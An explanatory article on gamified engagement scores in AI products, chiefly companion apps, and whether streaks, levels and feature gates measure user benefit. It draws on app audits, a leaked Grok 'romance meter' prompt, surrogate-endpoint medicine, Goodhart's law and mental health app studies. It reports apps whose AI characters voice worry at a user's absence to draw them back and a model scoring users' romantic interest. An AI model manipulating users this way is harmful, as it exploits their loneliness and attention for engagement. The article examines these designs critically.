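# Gamified engagement scores as measures of user benefit in AI products

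## What do AI products score, and what do the scores unlock?

Many AI products keep a running count of what their users do. A language app awards points for finished lessons, a wellness app shows how many days in a row someone has checked in, and a companion app, which mainly offers a simulated friendship or romance with an AI character, may assign a level to the "relationship". Often the product also keeps a feature locked until the score is high enough. Companies took most of these devices from games and use them to bring people back. But a high score, such as a 60-day streak, can also look like evidence that the product is helping the user. How strong that evidence is depends on what goes into the score and what counts as help.

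Engagement is a user's recorded activity in a product, such as opening it, sending messages or finishing tasks. An engagement score is a number that the product computes from that activity. Users see points, levels and streaks (counts of consecutive days of use that reset to zero after a missed day), but a company's private estimate of how likely someone is to return tomorrow is also an engagement score. A gate is a rule that opens a feature only when a score passes a threshold. Gamification is the use of game elements, such as points, levels, streaks and leaderboards, in a product that is not a game.

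Gates and gamification often come together, but they don't have to. A badge that opens nothing is gamification without a gate. For a gate with no game around it, take Kindroid, a companion app. The site editor behind AI Girlfriend App Guide's *Kindroid Review* (2026) paid $13.99 for a month's subscription on November 24, 2026, and found a further paid add-on still locked, with the note "Unlocks once you've used Kindroid a bit more." The note gave no points, no level and no threshold. (The review site earns referral fees from some rival apps, though not from Kindroid.)

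A hypothetical AI coach gives users 1 point for each message and 5 for each daily check-in, and unlocks a personal weekly plan at 100 points. Ana sends 100 trivial messages in one day and checks in once. She scores 100 + 5 = 105 and gets the plan. Ben has a ten-message conversation on each of four days, checks in each day, and gets something he can use from every conversation. He scores 40 + 20 = 60 and needs three more such days to unlock the plan.

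Better weights might seem to be the answer. If a message earns *m* points and a check-in earns *c*, a user who sends *n* messages and checks in on *d* days scores

S = m·n + c·d

With *m* at 1, no value of *c* keeps Ana out, because her messages alone earn 100 points. Suppose the company halves the message points to 0.5 and raises the check-in to 20. Ana now scores 70 and Ben scores 100, which is the right order, but Carl also scores 100 by tapping the check-in button on five days without writing a single message. The formula has no term for usefulness, so changing the weights only changes which pattern of use it favours.

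The coach's points are a proxy for user benefit, which is harder to measure. User benefit means how much the product improves the user's life or what they came for help with, such as symptoms, a skill or loneliness.

"User benefit" usually means one of three things. The first is whether people enjoy the product and are in a better mood for using it. The second is whether, on reflection, they are glad of the time they spent on it. The third is a measured outcome, such as a depression score or a language test result, regardless of what the user thinks of the product.

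A person's feelings during use, their later judgment of the time spent, and measured outcomes can give different answers about whether they benefited. Suppose a man talks to a companion app for an hour every evening through the winter. He enjoys it, and his mood lifts while he is talking. In spring he says he would rather have spent the hours phoning his brother, and his score on a loneliness questionnaire is the same as in autumn. The reverse can happen with language drills, which can be dull to do but well worth having done.

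How well engagement measures benefit depends partly on what the product offers. People mostly want enjoyment from a game, so hours of play are a decent guide to its value to them. Companion apps often promise more than enjoyment. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) quote an app-store description in which Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, offers better mental well-being. Neither enjoyment nor a long streak shows that a user's well-being has improved.

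### What the scores count

The simplest scores measure the volume of use by counting messages, minutes or lessons. For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (2026), Brigham, Qin and Kohno walked through 30 companion apps screen by screen in December 2025. Three of the apps gave users virtual currency for time spent. One of them, Anna AI Sweetheart, gave a "gem" for every five minutes. The language app Duolingo's learning-time metric also measures volume.

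Other scores measure how regularly someone uses the product, regardless of how long each visit lasts. Someone who studies for two minutes a day for 30 days has a streak of 30, while someone who studies for three hours every other day never gets past 1.

Completion scores rise when a user finishes a task, and how well they measure user benefit depends on who chose the tasks and why. Finishing a module in a course on anxiety at least suggests that the user has seen the material. Linky, a companion app, had tasks that gave the company data about the user. Brigham and colleagues found that it paid in-app currency to users who uploaded photos or supplied their height, weight and occupation.

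A newer type of score has an AI model read the conversation and award points for its quality. In principle, this could tell Ana from Ben, which a count of messages cannot do. The difficulty then lies in the instructions the company gives the model, and the best available example, from the chatbot Grok, shows how much the scores depend on them.

Finally, a product could score outcomes. It might raise a learner's level after a language test, or a patient's after a symptom questionnaire. This score measures a change in the user rather than the user's activity, so strictly it is no longer an engagement score. It also takes more work, because someone has to give the test. By contrast, both teams of auditors describe relationship levels in companion apps as rising with interaction.

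### What the gates withhold

Some gates withhold only decoration, such as an outfit for the character, and a user who never gets through loses little. Others withhold intimacy, such as a warmer tone, a closer "relationship" or sexual talk. Gates can also withhold capabilities, the things the product can do for the user. Brigham and colleagues give the example of levels that unlock the option to request photos from the character. Ben's weekly plan is also a capability, and withholding it is more serious because it might have helped him.

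Activity can also unlock a lower price, as when users watch advertisements to get what others buy with money. Six of the 30 apps gave in-app currency to users who watched advertisements, and in such apps the currency could be spent on generated images or clothes for the companion. Kindroid's add-on is an unusual related case, because customers must use the app to some extent before they can buy it.

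In romance apps, decorations that only change the companion's picture can also be intimate. Seven of the 30 apps let users dress the companion, mostly or entirely for payment, and six of those offered revealing outfits such as underwear or bikinis.

Levels appeared in 12 of the 30 apps. Some belonged to the companion and rose through interaction, while others marked the user's standing in the app, such as a "creator level" for people who make characters. Brigham and colleagues sampled by popularity from 489 apps: the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from everything below. Seven of the top ten had levels, compared with five of the other twenty. The researchers warn against treating such counts as representative. The gap could be partly chance because the groups are so small, and larger companies may also build more features. Still, a person who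 picks a well-known companion app has a good chance of encountering levels.

### Five companion apps, screen by screen

Rauh and colleagues studied fewer apps in more depth. They compiled a list of more than 130 from an earlier market survey and from searches for "ai companion" in the Irish and UK Google Play Stores in November 2025. They kept the apps that focus on simulating relationships and let users customise the character to a fair degree, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

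One researcher followed a script through each app in three rounds, recording the screen. In the first round, the researcher opened an account and created a character. The second covered everything available before payment, including settings, shops and mini-games. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then cancelled. The script also included leaving the app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noting any notifications, and returning to send a message.

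The whole team annotated the first round together to agree on a method. In later rounds, two people independently annotated each app, then met to compare and merge their notes. They marked manipulative interface design, human-like presentation of the character, stereotypes, erotica and technical faults. The team used a second annotator to catch what the other had missed and did not aim for full agreement.

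Three of the five apps, Linky, Paradot and Replika, track a "relationship" level with a given character. Certain actions move the user towards the next level, and new levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character. Paradot awards "relationship points", but the annotators recorded sudden level-ups with no explanation. Game players can usually work out what earned a reward, whereas a Paradot user may see the "relationship" advance without knowing what the advance measures.

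Around the levels sits a second layer of rewards.

| App | "Relationship" level | Currency for the first visit of the day | Other rewards and rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Yes | None of the schemes listed for the apps below |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | Currency for turning on notifications and exploring features; daily tasks; user leaderboards |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | Currency for turning on notifications, exploring features and inviting friends |
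| HiWaifu | No | No | Currency for exploring features and inviting friends |
| Nomi | No | No | No games, levels or shops |

Linky gamifies use the most. Its leaderboards rank users by how much they use a wide range of features, and its game centre offers slot-machine games. It also puts the daily currency reward on the subscription screen, so users who collect it are likely to see the prices every day. In Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu, users can publish characters for others to talk to, and they earn currency for making more characters and for making popular ones.

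Some products also reward users for inviting friends, or for following the company on TikTok as Linky does, which raises user and follower counts. Rauh and colleagues point out that this kind of growth may have little to do with whether people had a good experience. An investor or parent who looks at downloads and follower counts instead of in-app scores may therefore be looking at numbers raised by the same reward schemes.

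Nomi is the only one of the five largest companion apps without levels, so a companion app can do well without them. But Nomi still pressures users to return. All five apps used what game researchers call "playing by appointment", a design that gets people to come back on the product's schedule. Apps without a daily reward might instead send a notification, or a message in which the character expressed worry about the user's absence.

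Rauh and colleagues conclude that the levels exist to reward a simulated relationship and ultimately to make money. They add that gamification directly contradicts the apps' claims to help people practise realistic social interaction or calm their anxiety. Their screen recordings support their description of the incentives well, but the contradiction is harder to establish from a walk-through. They did not measure users' social skills or anxiety, and a gamified app could still help some people. They acknowledge that the method shows an app's design and likely use, not how people respond to it. The study also covers only a new user's first encounters with the apps as they were in November 2025, so it misses whatever unlocks at higher levels. The annotators did not always agree on whether a level gate is a dark pattern, an interface that steers users towards choices that benefit the designer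 but harm the user.

### Grok's companions and the romance meter

Relationship levels have also appeared in a general-purpose chatbot. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companions to its chatbot Grok for paying users (Euronews, 2025). The first were Ani, a flirtatious anime character, and Bad Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda. The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* described a gamelike function in which users progress through "levels" of conversation.

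Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the levels worked. The American nonprofit, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 22, 2026, using teen test accounts and both free and paid plans. Users raised their relationship level by spending time talking to the companion and doing things it "likes". Keeping up a streak unlocked clothing for the character. The testers judged that these features create dependency, but they did not follow real users to see whether it developed.

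These findings apply to Grok as of mid-January 2026. No equally careful test since then has confirmed that the levels and streaks are still in place, and xAI may have changed or dropped them.

How could software decide that a user had done something Ani "likes"? A likely answer comes from cyoungberg, in *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, an undated file on the code-sharing site GitHub that appears to hold the companions' settings. It includes prompts for a "romance meter". After a message, a language model receives the conversation so far, along with a description of Ani and a list of criteria, and returns a change to the meter. One criterion asks whether the user is showing "genuine interest in you as a person", where "you" is Ani. The points vary with the stage of the relationship:

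| What the user does | Neutral stage | Interested stage | Intimate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows creativity, kindness and "genuine curiosity" about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Opens up about their own life, hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Offers sexual compliments or topics | not listed | not listed | +5 to +10 |
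| Is rude or off-putting | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −3 to −10 |

In the file, a request for Ani to change her outfit is also locked until the user has 200 experience points, under a label that refers to level 3. It is unclear how those points relate to the meter, which runs from 0 to 100.

xAI has not confirmed the file, so it needs some support from elsewhere. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website was exposing the prompts behind its characters, Ani among them, which makes a leak of this kind plausible. A separately posted copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, has nearly the same character description. It also has a telling detail. In the GitHub file, each band of the meter comes with an instruction about Ani's voice. The English text of the other copy includes the instruction for the "neutral" band, word for word, while the Chinese version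 on the same page has a translation of the one for "interested". The simplest explanation is that someone captured the prompt at two different scores, and that the score changed how Ani spoke. If so, the meter controlled access to intimacy all along the scale, with no visible lock.

This is good, though unofficial, evidence that at least one product had a model grade whether a user's engagement was genuine. The model graded the user's interest in Ani, a fictional character. At the neutral stage, a user could earn at most 3 points for opening up about a hard year, while a sincere romantic remark could earn 10. Ordinary conversation earned nothing, even when the user needed it. None of the criteria measures whether the user is better off. The prompts also have the model consider the companion's latest reply, so the user's score depends partly on text the user didn't write.

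The company behind the invented coach could instead instruct a model to grade conversations for signs that they were useful, which would give Ben a better chance of getting his weekly plan. But the model would have only the transcript, and much of the benefit to Ben may have come after he closed the app.

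## When is a usage score a valid measure of benefit?

Nobody can observe user benefit directly, so a company that treats its points as a measure of benefit should justify doing so. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and anxiety. The company has to establish what they call construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of construct validity, which matters when no single criterion can settle whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test is easier to check when everyone accepts the same criterion. For example, an air force can give recruits an aptitude test and later correlate their scores with their flying grades. User benefit has no such criterion, because mood during use, later judgment and measured outcomes can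 disagree. A company therefore needs several kinds of evidence to show that a usage score measures benefit.

Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), brought construct validity to the study of computational systems and divided it into parts, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) condenses to a line each. For the hypothetical AI coach, which gives 1 point for a message and 5 for a daily check-in, they come to this:

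| Part of construct validity | What the company would have to show about the points |
|---|---|
| Face | The points look like a plausible measure of benefit |
| Content | The formula covers everything that matters about benefit |
| Convergent | Points rise and fall with other measures of benefit, such as a symptom questionnaire |
| Discriminant | Points do not mostly reflect something else, such as free time |
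| Predictive | Points predict something outside the app, such as fewer sick days in the following months |
| Hypothesis | Points fit what researchers already know about benefit, for example by rising after advice that works |
| Consequential | Using the points has acceptable effects, including on people who never get through the gate |

The coach's points are very reliable, since a recount would give the same total, but that doesn't make a count of messages a measure of benefit. The points lack content validity because the formula has no term for usefulness. Ana's 105 points suggest a problem with discriminant validity too, because they reflect a day when she had time to spare. If the points also failed to predict anything outside the app, either the company never clearly defined benefit or the formula measures its definition poorly, as *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science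 Measurement Challenge* (2025) explains.

A usage score is more valid for some purposes than for others. A score of zero is good evidence that someone gets nothing from the coach, because a person who never opens it can hardly benefit. The difference between Ben's 60 and Ana's 105 is much harder to interpret.

### The stricter test from medicine

Suppose the coach's points correlate with improvement, and the average score rises after the company adds a streak. The company can't conclude from the correlation that its users are better off, because the correlation describes how users differed under the old design, not the effect of the new one.

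Medical researchers know this problem well from surrogate endpoints, which are early or convenient measures they use in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. Surrogates make trials smaller, quicker and cheaper, so drug companies have good reason to want them. The best-known warning about relying on them comes from cardiology.

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to hope that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those 1,727 were then randomly assigned to receive the active drug or a placebo, so the surrogate measure (extra beats) had already improved in every patient in the main comparison.

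After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The trial's preliminary report, *Effect of encainide and flecainide on mortality in a randomized trial* (1989), reports that the risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

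The extra beats were a warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them, but it was a mistake to assume that this would remove the danger. The same mistake can happen on a smaller scale with an app. When an unhappy user stops opening the coach, that is also a warning sign, and a streak that keeps him tapping may remove it and leave him just as unhappy.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice defined what makes a surrogate safe to use. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome (quoted in Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of T given Z. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the four conditions researchers commonly use. The right-hand column applies them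 to the coach, with the new streak as the treatment and points as the surrogate.

| In symbols | In words | For the coach |
|---|---|---|
| f(T \| Z) ≠ f(T) | The treatment affects the true outcome | The streak changes users' symptoms |
| f(S \| Z) ≠ f(S) | The treatment affects the surrogate | The streak changes users' points |
| f(T \| S) ≠ f(T) | The true outcome depends on the surrogate | Symptoms differ between users with many points and users with few |
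| f(T \| S, Z) = f(T \| S) | Given the surrogate, the treatment adds no information about the outcome | Among users with equal points, those with the streak have the same symptoms as those without |

The condition in the bottom row is the hardest to meet, because the points must capture the whole effect of the streak on symptoms. Even a perfect correlation between points and symptoms does not guarantee this, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates with two straight lines on a graph.

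Suppose that without the streak, every 10 points in the coach go with exactly 1 point of improvement on a symptom questionnaire. The average user has 60 points and improves by 6. With the streak, many check-ins become empty taps, and every 10 points go with only half a point of improvement. The average score rises to 100, but the average improvement falls to 5. The correlation between points and improvement is 1 within each version of the coach, yet the company would be wrong to treat the higher average score as a sign that users benefit more.

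Points cannot show that the coach is better than nothing, because people without the coach have no points to compare. Drug trials don't have this problem, since a patient's heartbeat can be measured on placebo too. Points could at most stand in for benefit when the company compares two versions of the coach.

Prentice's conditions are also hard to apply. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls them conceptually important but of limited practical use. Many statisticians instead pool several trials and check whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the true outcome. An app company that runs frequent experiments is well placed to do this, provided that some of those experiments measure symptoms or skills as well as clicks.

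Even then, the answer would hold only for the kinds of change the company had tested. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Hormone replacement therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events. Similarly, a rise in points might mean more learning when it comes from better lessons but not when it comes from a streak.

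### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Streaks and gates reward the score, which gives people a reason to raise it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. In its example, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can only see a proxy, M, and accepts whatever has M ≥ c. A gate follows the same rule, with the coach's points as M, benefit as G and 100 as c.

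In the regressional form, which affects every imperfect measure, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing people with high scores then selects for both benefit and noise. The coach's top scorers include people it helps a great deal, but also retired people with plenty of free time and people who like collecting points. As a group, they probably benefit more than average, but by less than their scores suggest.

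Extremal failures happen when a reward pushes people outside the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. For example, a language app might have data only on people who do one to four lessons a day, and within that range, those who do more lessons learn more. If the company then offers a prize for doing 30 lessons a day, some users may race through the easiest ones, and the old data can't show whether they are learning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extrapolation in statistics and notes that it is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply. A daily cap on points would help here, but it would not reduce noise.

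The causal form arises when the company raises the score without changing what made it informative. Motivated people may open a meditation app every day and also meditate on the bus, and the practice on the bus may be what calms them. Motivation is then a confounder, a third factor that makes use and outcome correlate by affecting both. If the company awards coins for opening the app, people open it more but don't practice more on the bus. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a system that selects for length can end up with longer answers that are no better.

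Adversarial failures occur when other people game a measure to serve their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the money. Carl, who reaches 100 points by tapping the check-in button, is a mild case. Users have many other tactics, and the company's own staff can game the score too. If a product team's bonus depends on the number of lessons completed, the team can double that number by cutting every lesson in half, without any user studying longer.

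One feature can cause several of these failures at once. The regressional form is the easiest of the four to quantify, and it is serious on its own when the score correlates only weakly with benefit.

### What a weak correlation does to a gate

Suppose a gate opens for the top 20% of users by score. Assume that score and benefit are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and their relationship is linear, and let r be their correlation. A user whose score is *z* standard deviations above average then has an expected benefit r × *z* standard deviations above average.

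The top 20% of a bell curve begins 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The height of the curve at that point is 0.28, and dividing it by 0.20 gives the average score of everyone beyond it, 1.40. The users whom the gate admits therefore have an average benefit of

1.40 × r

standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.5, a strong correlation for this kind of data, that comes to 0.70. With r = 0.16, about the size of the link that research on mental health apps suggests, it is 0.22.

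The consequences are easier to see with 1,000 users, of whom the gate admits 200:

| Correlation r | Average benefit of the 200 admitted | Admitted users who benefit more than average | Admitted users from among the 200 who benefit most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.16 | 0.22 | 118 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 156 | 87 |
| 1 (a perfect measure) | 1.40 | 200 | 200 |

When the correlation between score and benefit is 0.16, only about 59% of the people admitted benefit more than average, compared with 50% under a lottery. The cutoff also excludes 147 of the 200 people who benefit most. This hardly matters for a decorative badge, but if a company used the same cutoff to decide who gets a useful plan, most of its decisions would be close to random.

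The calculation can make the score look more valid than it is. It ranks users against one another, so "more than average" may still mean no benefit if the average user gets none. It also does not show that the product caused anyone's improvement, since motivation could produce the whole correlation.

Whether a usage score is a valid measure of benefit depends partly on how its errors are distributed. Message counts have no upper limit, and a few people may send thousands, so the scores may not follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which the proxy (here, the usage score) equals the goal (benefit) plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. When extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the correlation turns negative among the highest scores,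 so within this group people with higher scores tend to benefit less. A company could find out whether its app's scores behave this way by comparing outcomes among its heaviest users.

All these figures also depend on the correlation holding once the company starts to reward the score. A company may measure r at 0.16 when points unlock nothing, and later require a minimum score for some kinds of access. Some users will then earn points just to get that access, so the 0.16 was measured under conditions that no longer apply.

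### How use can rise while benefit falls

In the model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), a company that sincerely wants to make its users happy can still harm them by maximising engagement, even if no users are trying to cheat. This is a worse problem than engagement being a noisy measure of benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective, and count the reflective one's preferences as what the person actually wants. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive side wants another with probability *p*, in which case the user continues without thinking about it. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay.

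While the reflective side is still interested, an item is worth *v* to the user on average. After each item its interest continues with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Once interest has run out, further items are worth nothing and still cost *W*, but the user gets away only when the impulsive side lets go. The expected length of a visit, L, and its expected benefit, B, are then

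L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

B = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term describes the part of the visit that the user wanted, and the second describes the part that impulse added. The added part lengthens the visit but reduces the benefit. If B would be negative, the user's reflective side never opens the app.

Take *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so that people want five items on average, and let the company make its content steadily more moreish:

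| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

A manager who sees only the middle column sees visits double in length before the user stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this pattern may explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit.

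Now suppose the company improves the content instead, so that *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.9. The average visit again has ten items, but the benefit is now 10. The company therefore cannot tell from session lengths alone whether a visit was very good or worthless.

Moreish content, which is hard to put down, is sometimes also more valuable, and then use and benefit rise together up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The second condition matters because a visit can be long even when the content isn't moreish. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that takes twenty messages to give an answer that needed two has the same fault, and it scores higher on a count of messages.

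The model is theoretical and makes convenient assumptions, including that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them. It shows that use and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. Measuring the frequency requires an estimate of how much use people would rather have avoided.

The best-known estimate comes from a social media study, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so it was not strictly limited to social media.

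A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not lift immediately. Although nobody paid them to set limits, their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would forgo an average of $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for limits on their own phones is hard to explain unless they expected to use them more than they wanted to.

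In a separate random draw, some participants were chosen to receive $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during a three-week period. They used the apps 56 minutes less a day. Between three and six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using them 12 minutes less a day, which suggests that use is habit-forming, so people who use less now also want less later.

Allcott and colleagues used both results in an economic model. They assumed that the limits removed all of people's self-control problems, so they treated 22 minutes a day as the direct effect of those problems. They then added the effect of habit, since overuse on one day strengthens the habit that leads to overuse on the next. They estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day in total, or 31% of use.

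The 31% figure depends on assumptions about the form of demand and how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The study included no AI companion or AI coach, so the figure is not an estimate for those products, but it suggests that unwanted use is not rare. The average also hides large differences between participants. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) returned to the experiment six years later in *Digital addiction* and report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, all of which a usage score would count as engagement.

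### Is free choice evidence of value?

A good defense of usage scores is that adults who come back to a product day after day, when they could do something else, presumably get something out of it. An outsider with a questionnaire may miss what that is.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that people lose about $4.62 each over three weeks from overusing social media, or roughly $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform, meaning the value people get beyond what they pay, run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. By these figures, people use social media too much but are still better off with it than without it. The same can be true of systems that personalise what they show. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, think choices are an imperfect guide to welfare, but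 they cite a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers better off than a uniform bestseller list, though some gained much more than others.

Surplus figures of this kind are based on people's choices or statements about what a product is worth to them. They are evidence of benefit as the user judges it, and would be the same even if the user's loneliness had not changed.

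The model of impulsive and reflective preferences also gives the reply some support. In that model, reflective preferences determine whether a person starts a visit, and impulse can only prolong it, so a person who keeps starting visits must expect them to be worthwhile. Repeat visits are therefore better evidence of value than long ones, and retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, is a better proxy than minutes. But coming back shows only that a visit seems better than the alternatives, not by how much.

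Repeat use is evidence of benefit only if people think about whether to return, and many open an app before they have thought about it. They must also be able to judge the benefit. Language learners know whether lessons are fun, but are much worse at judging how many words they will remember in six months. Finally, people must return because they want what the app provides. On day 200 of a streak, opening the app also preserves the streak, so the visit no longer shows that the user wants the lesson.

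Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell engaging features from addictive ones. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more use in future, and addictive if they use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A company could apply this test to streaks by letting new users decide whether to turn the feature on before they have a streak to lose.

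Free choice is weakest as evidence of benefit when the product helps create the want it satisfies. Ruan (2026) makes this point in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* about AI systems that persuade and personalise while responding to people's requests. If a companion app shows a character worried by a user's absence and he returns to reassure it, he has chosen freely, but the app gave him the reason to return.

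## Do people who use mental health apps more get better?

Mental health apps are a good place to compare usage scores with outcomes because many trials record both what people do in an app and how they answer a symptom questionnaire. On average, people who use the apps more improve slightly more, but it is much less clear whether the extra use causes the improvement.

### How strong is the link?

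*Association between user engagement and clinical outcomes in smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest estimate of how engagement relates to clinical outcomes. It reviews 28 randomised trials of apps for people with raised symptoms of depression or anxiety. Most of the apps taught cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and only two trials included a chatbot. The trials measured engagement in more than 40 ways, from logins to the number of characters patients typed in messages.

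Across the thirteen trials with enough data to pool, the average correlation between engagement and improvement was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21). Differences in engagement are therefore associated with less than 3% of the variation in improvement. Seven more studies reported no significant link without giving a figure. When Linardon and colleagues counted those as zero, the average fell to 0.11 (0.06 to 0.16). Zero may be too low, since a non-significant correlation can still be a small positive one. But the average could also be too high, because some researchers may have looked for a link, found none and not reported it.

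| What the app counted | Trials pooled | Correlation with improvement (95% interval) | Individual tests that were significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities or tasks completed | 9 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) | 8 of 42 |
| Time in the app | 3 | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.31) | 1 of 8 |
| Sessions or app opens | 6 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 3 of 16 |
| Days of use | 2 | 0.11 (−0.15 to 0.37) | 1 of 8 |
| Other measures | none | not pooled | 3 of 15 |

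Completed activities have the strongest estimated link to improvement, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could be due to chance. Days of use, the measure closest to a streak, has the least evidence, with two trials and an interval that runs from a weak negative link to a fairly strong positive one.

Only 16 of the 89 tests were significant, all in the expected direction. (The article's text gives lower totals, such as 34 tests of completed activities, but its table shows that 34 is the number of non-significant results.) Most of the app groups had fewer than 100 people, so many more significant results were unlikely. If the true correlation is 0.16, a study of 60 users has about a 23% chance of finding it significant, and an 80% chance requires about 300 users. A real but weak link would therefore produce about this many null results.

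An earlier review, *Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* (Gan, McGillivray and colleagues, 2021), found a stronger link. It pooled 20 studies with 1,808 participants and reported a correlation of 0.24 (0.25 in the results section), but 16 of the 35 studies it reviewed had found no significant association.

The two reviews covered different products. Thirty of the 35 programmes in the earlier review were online courses that people mostly took on a computer. Its pooled measure was the number of modules completed, which is better evidence that someone received the treatment than opening an app. The most comparable measure for apps is completed activities, at 0.19, which is not far below the earlier review's 0.24. For scores built from sessions or days, the lower estimates are a better guide.

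### Why the correlation is not the effect of use

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the app at random, but the people who get it choose how much to use it. The correlations above compare heavy and light users within the app group, so randomisation doesn't make the two alike. Motivation may confound these correlations too, if heavy users are also doing more outside the app to get well.

People who use a mental health app more may also get more help from other people. Gan and colleagues describe a trial of an online depression programme in which people who completed more sessions and spent more time on it ended with fewer symptoms. The association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for whether participants had email support.

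Comparing users with non-users has the same weakness. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, with people who registered but never became active. The active users reported better mental and physical health, less use of acute care, better management of chronic conditions and better functioning at work. The paper rules out a causal reading but describes the consistency across such different areas as somewhat encouraging. But we would also expect this consistency if the active users were already doing better, or taking better care of themselves, when they registered.

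Improvement can also come first and keep people going. Aurora, a Mexican CBT app, has eight modules that unlock in order. In López-Tello, Pérez-Gómez and colleagues' *Aurora* (2025), each additional module completed was associated with a drop of 0.38 points in anxiety and 0.41 points in depression, from average starting scores of 13.2 and 11.1. The researchers call this a dose-response relationship, meaning that more use goes with more improvement, and suggest that gamification and reminders could make the app more effective. But the study had 38 participants and no control group, and everyone was taking psychiatric medication. The same pattern could appear even if the modules did nothing, because a person whose medication starts working in the second week may find the energy for module three, while someone who feels no better has little reason to continue.

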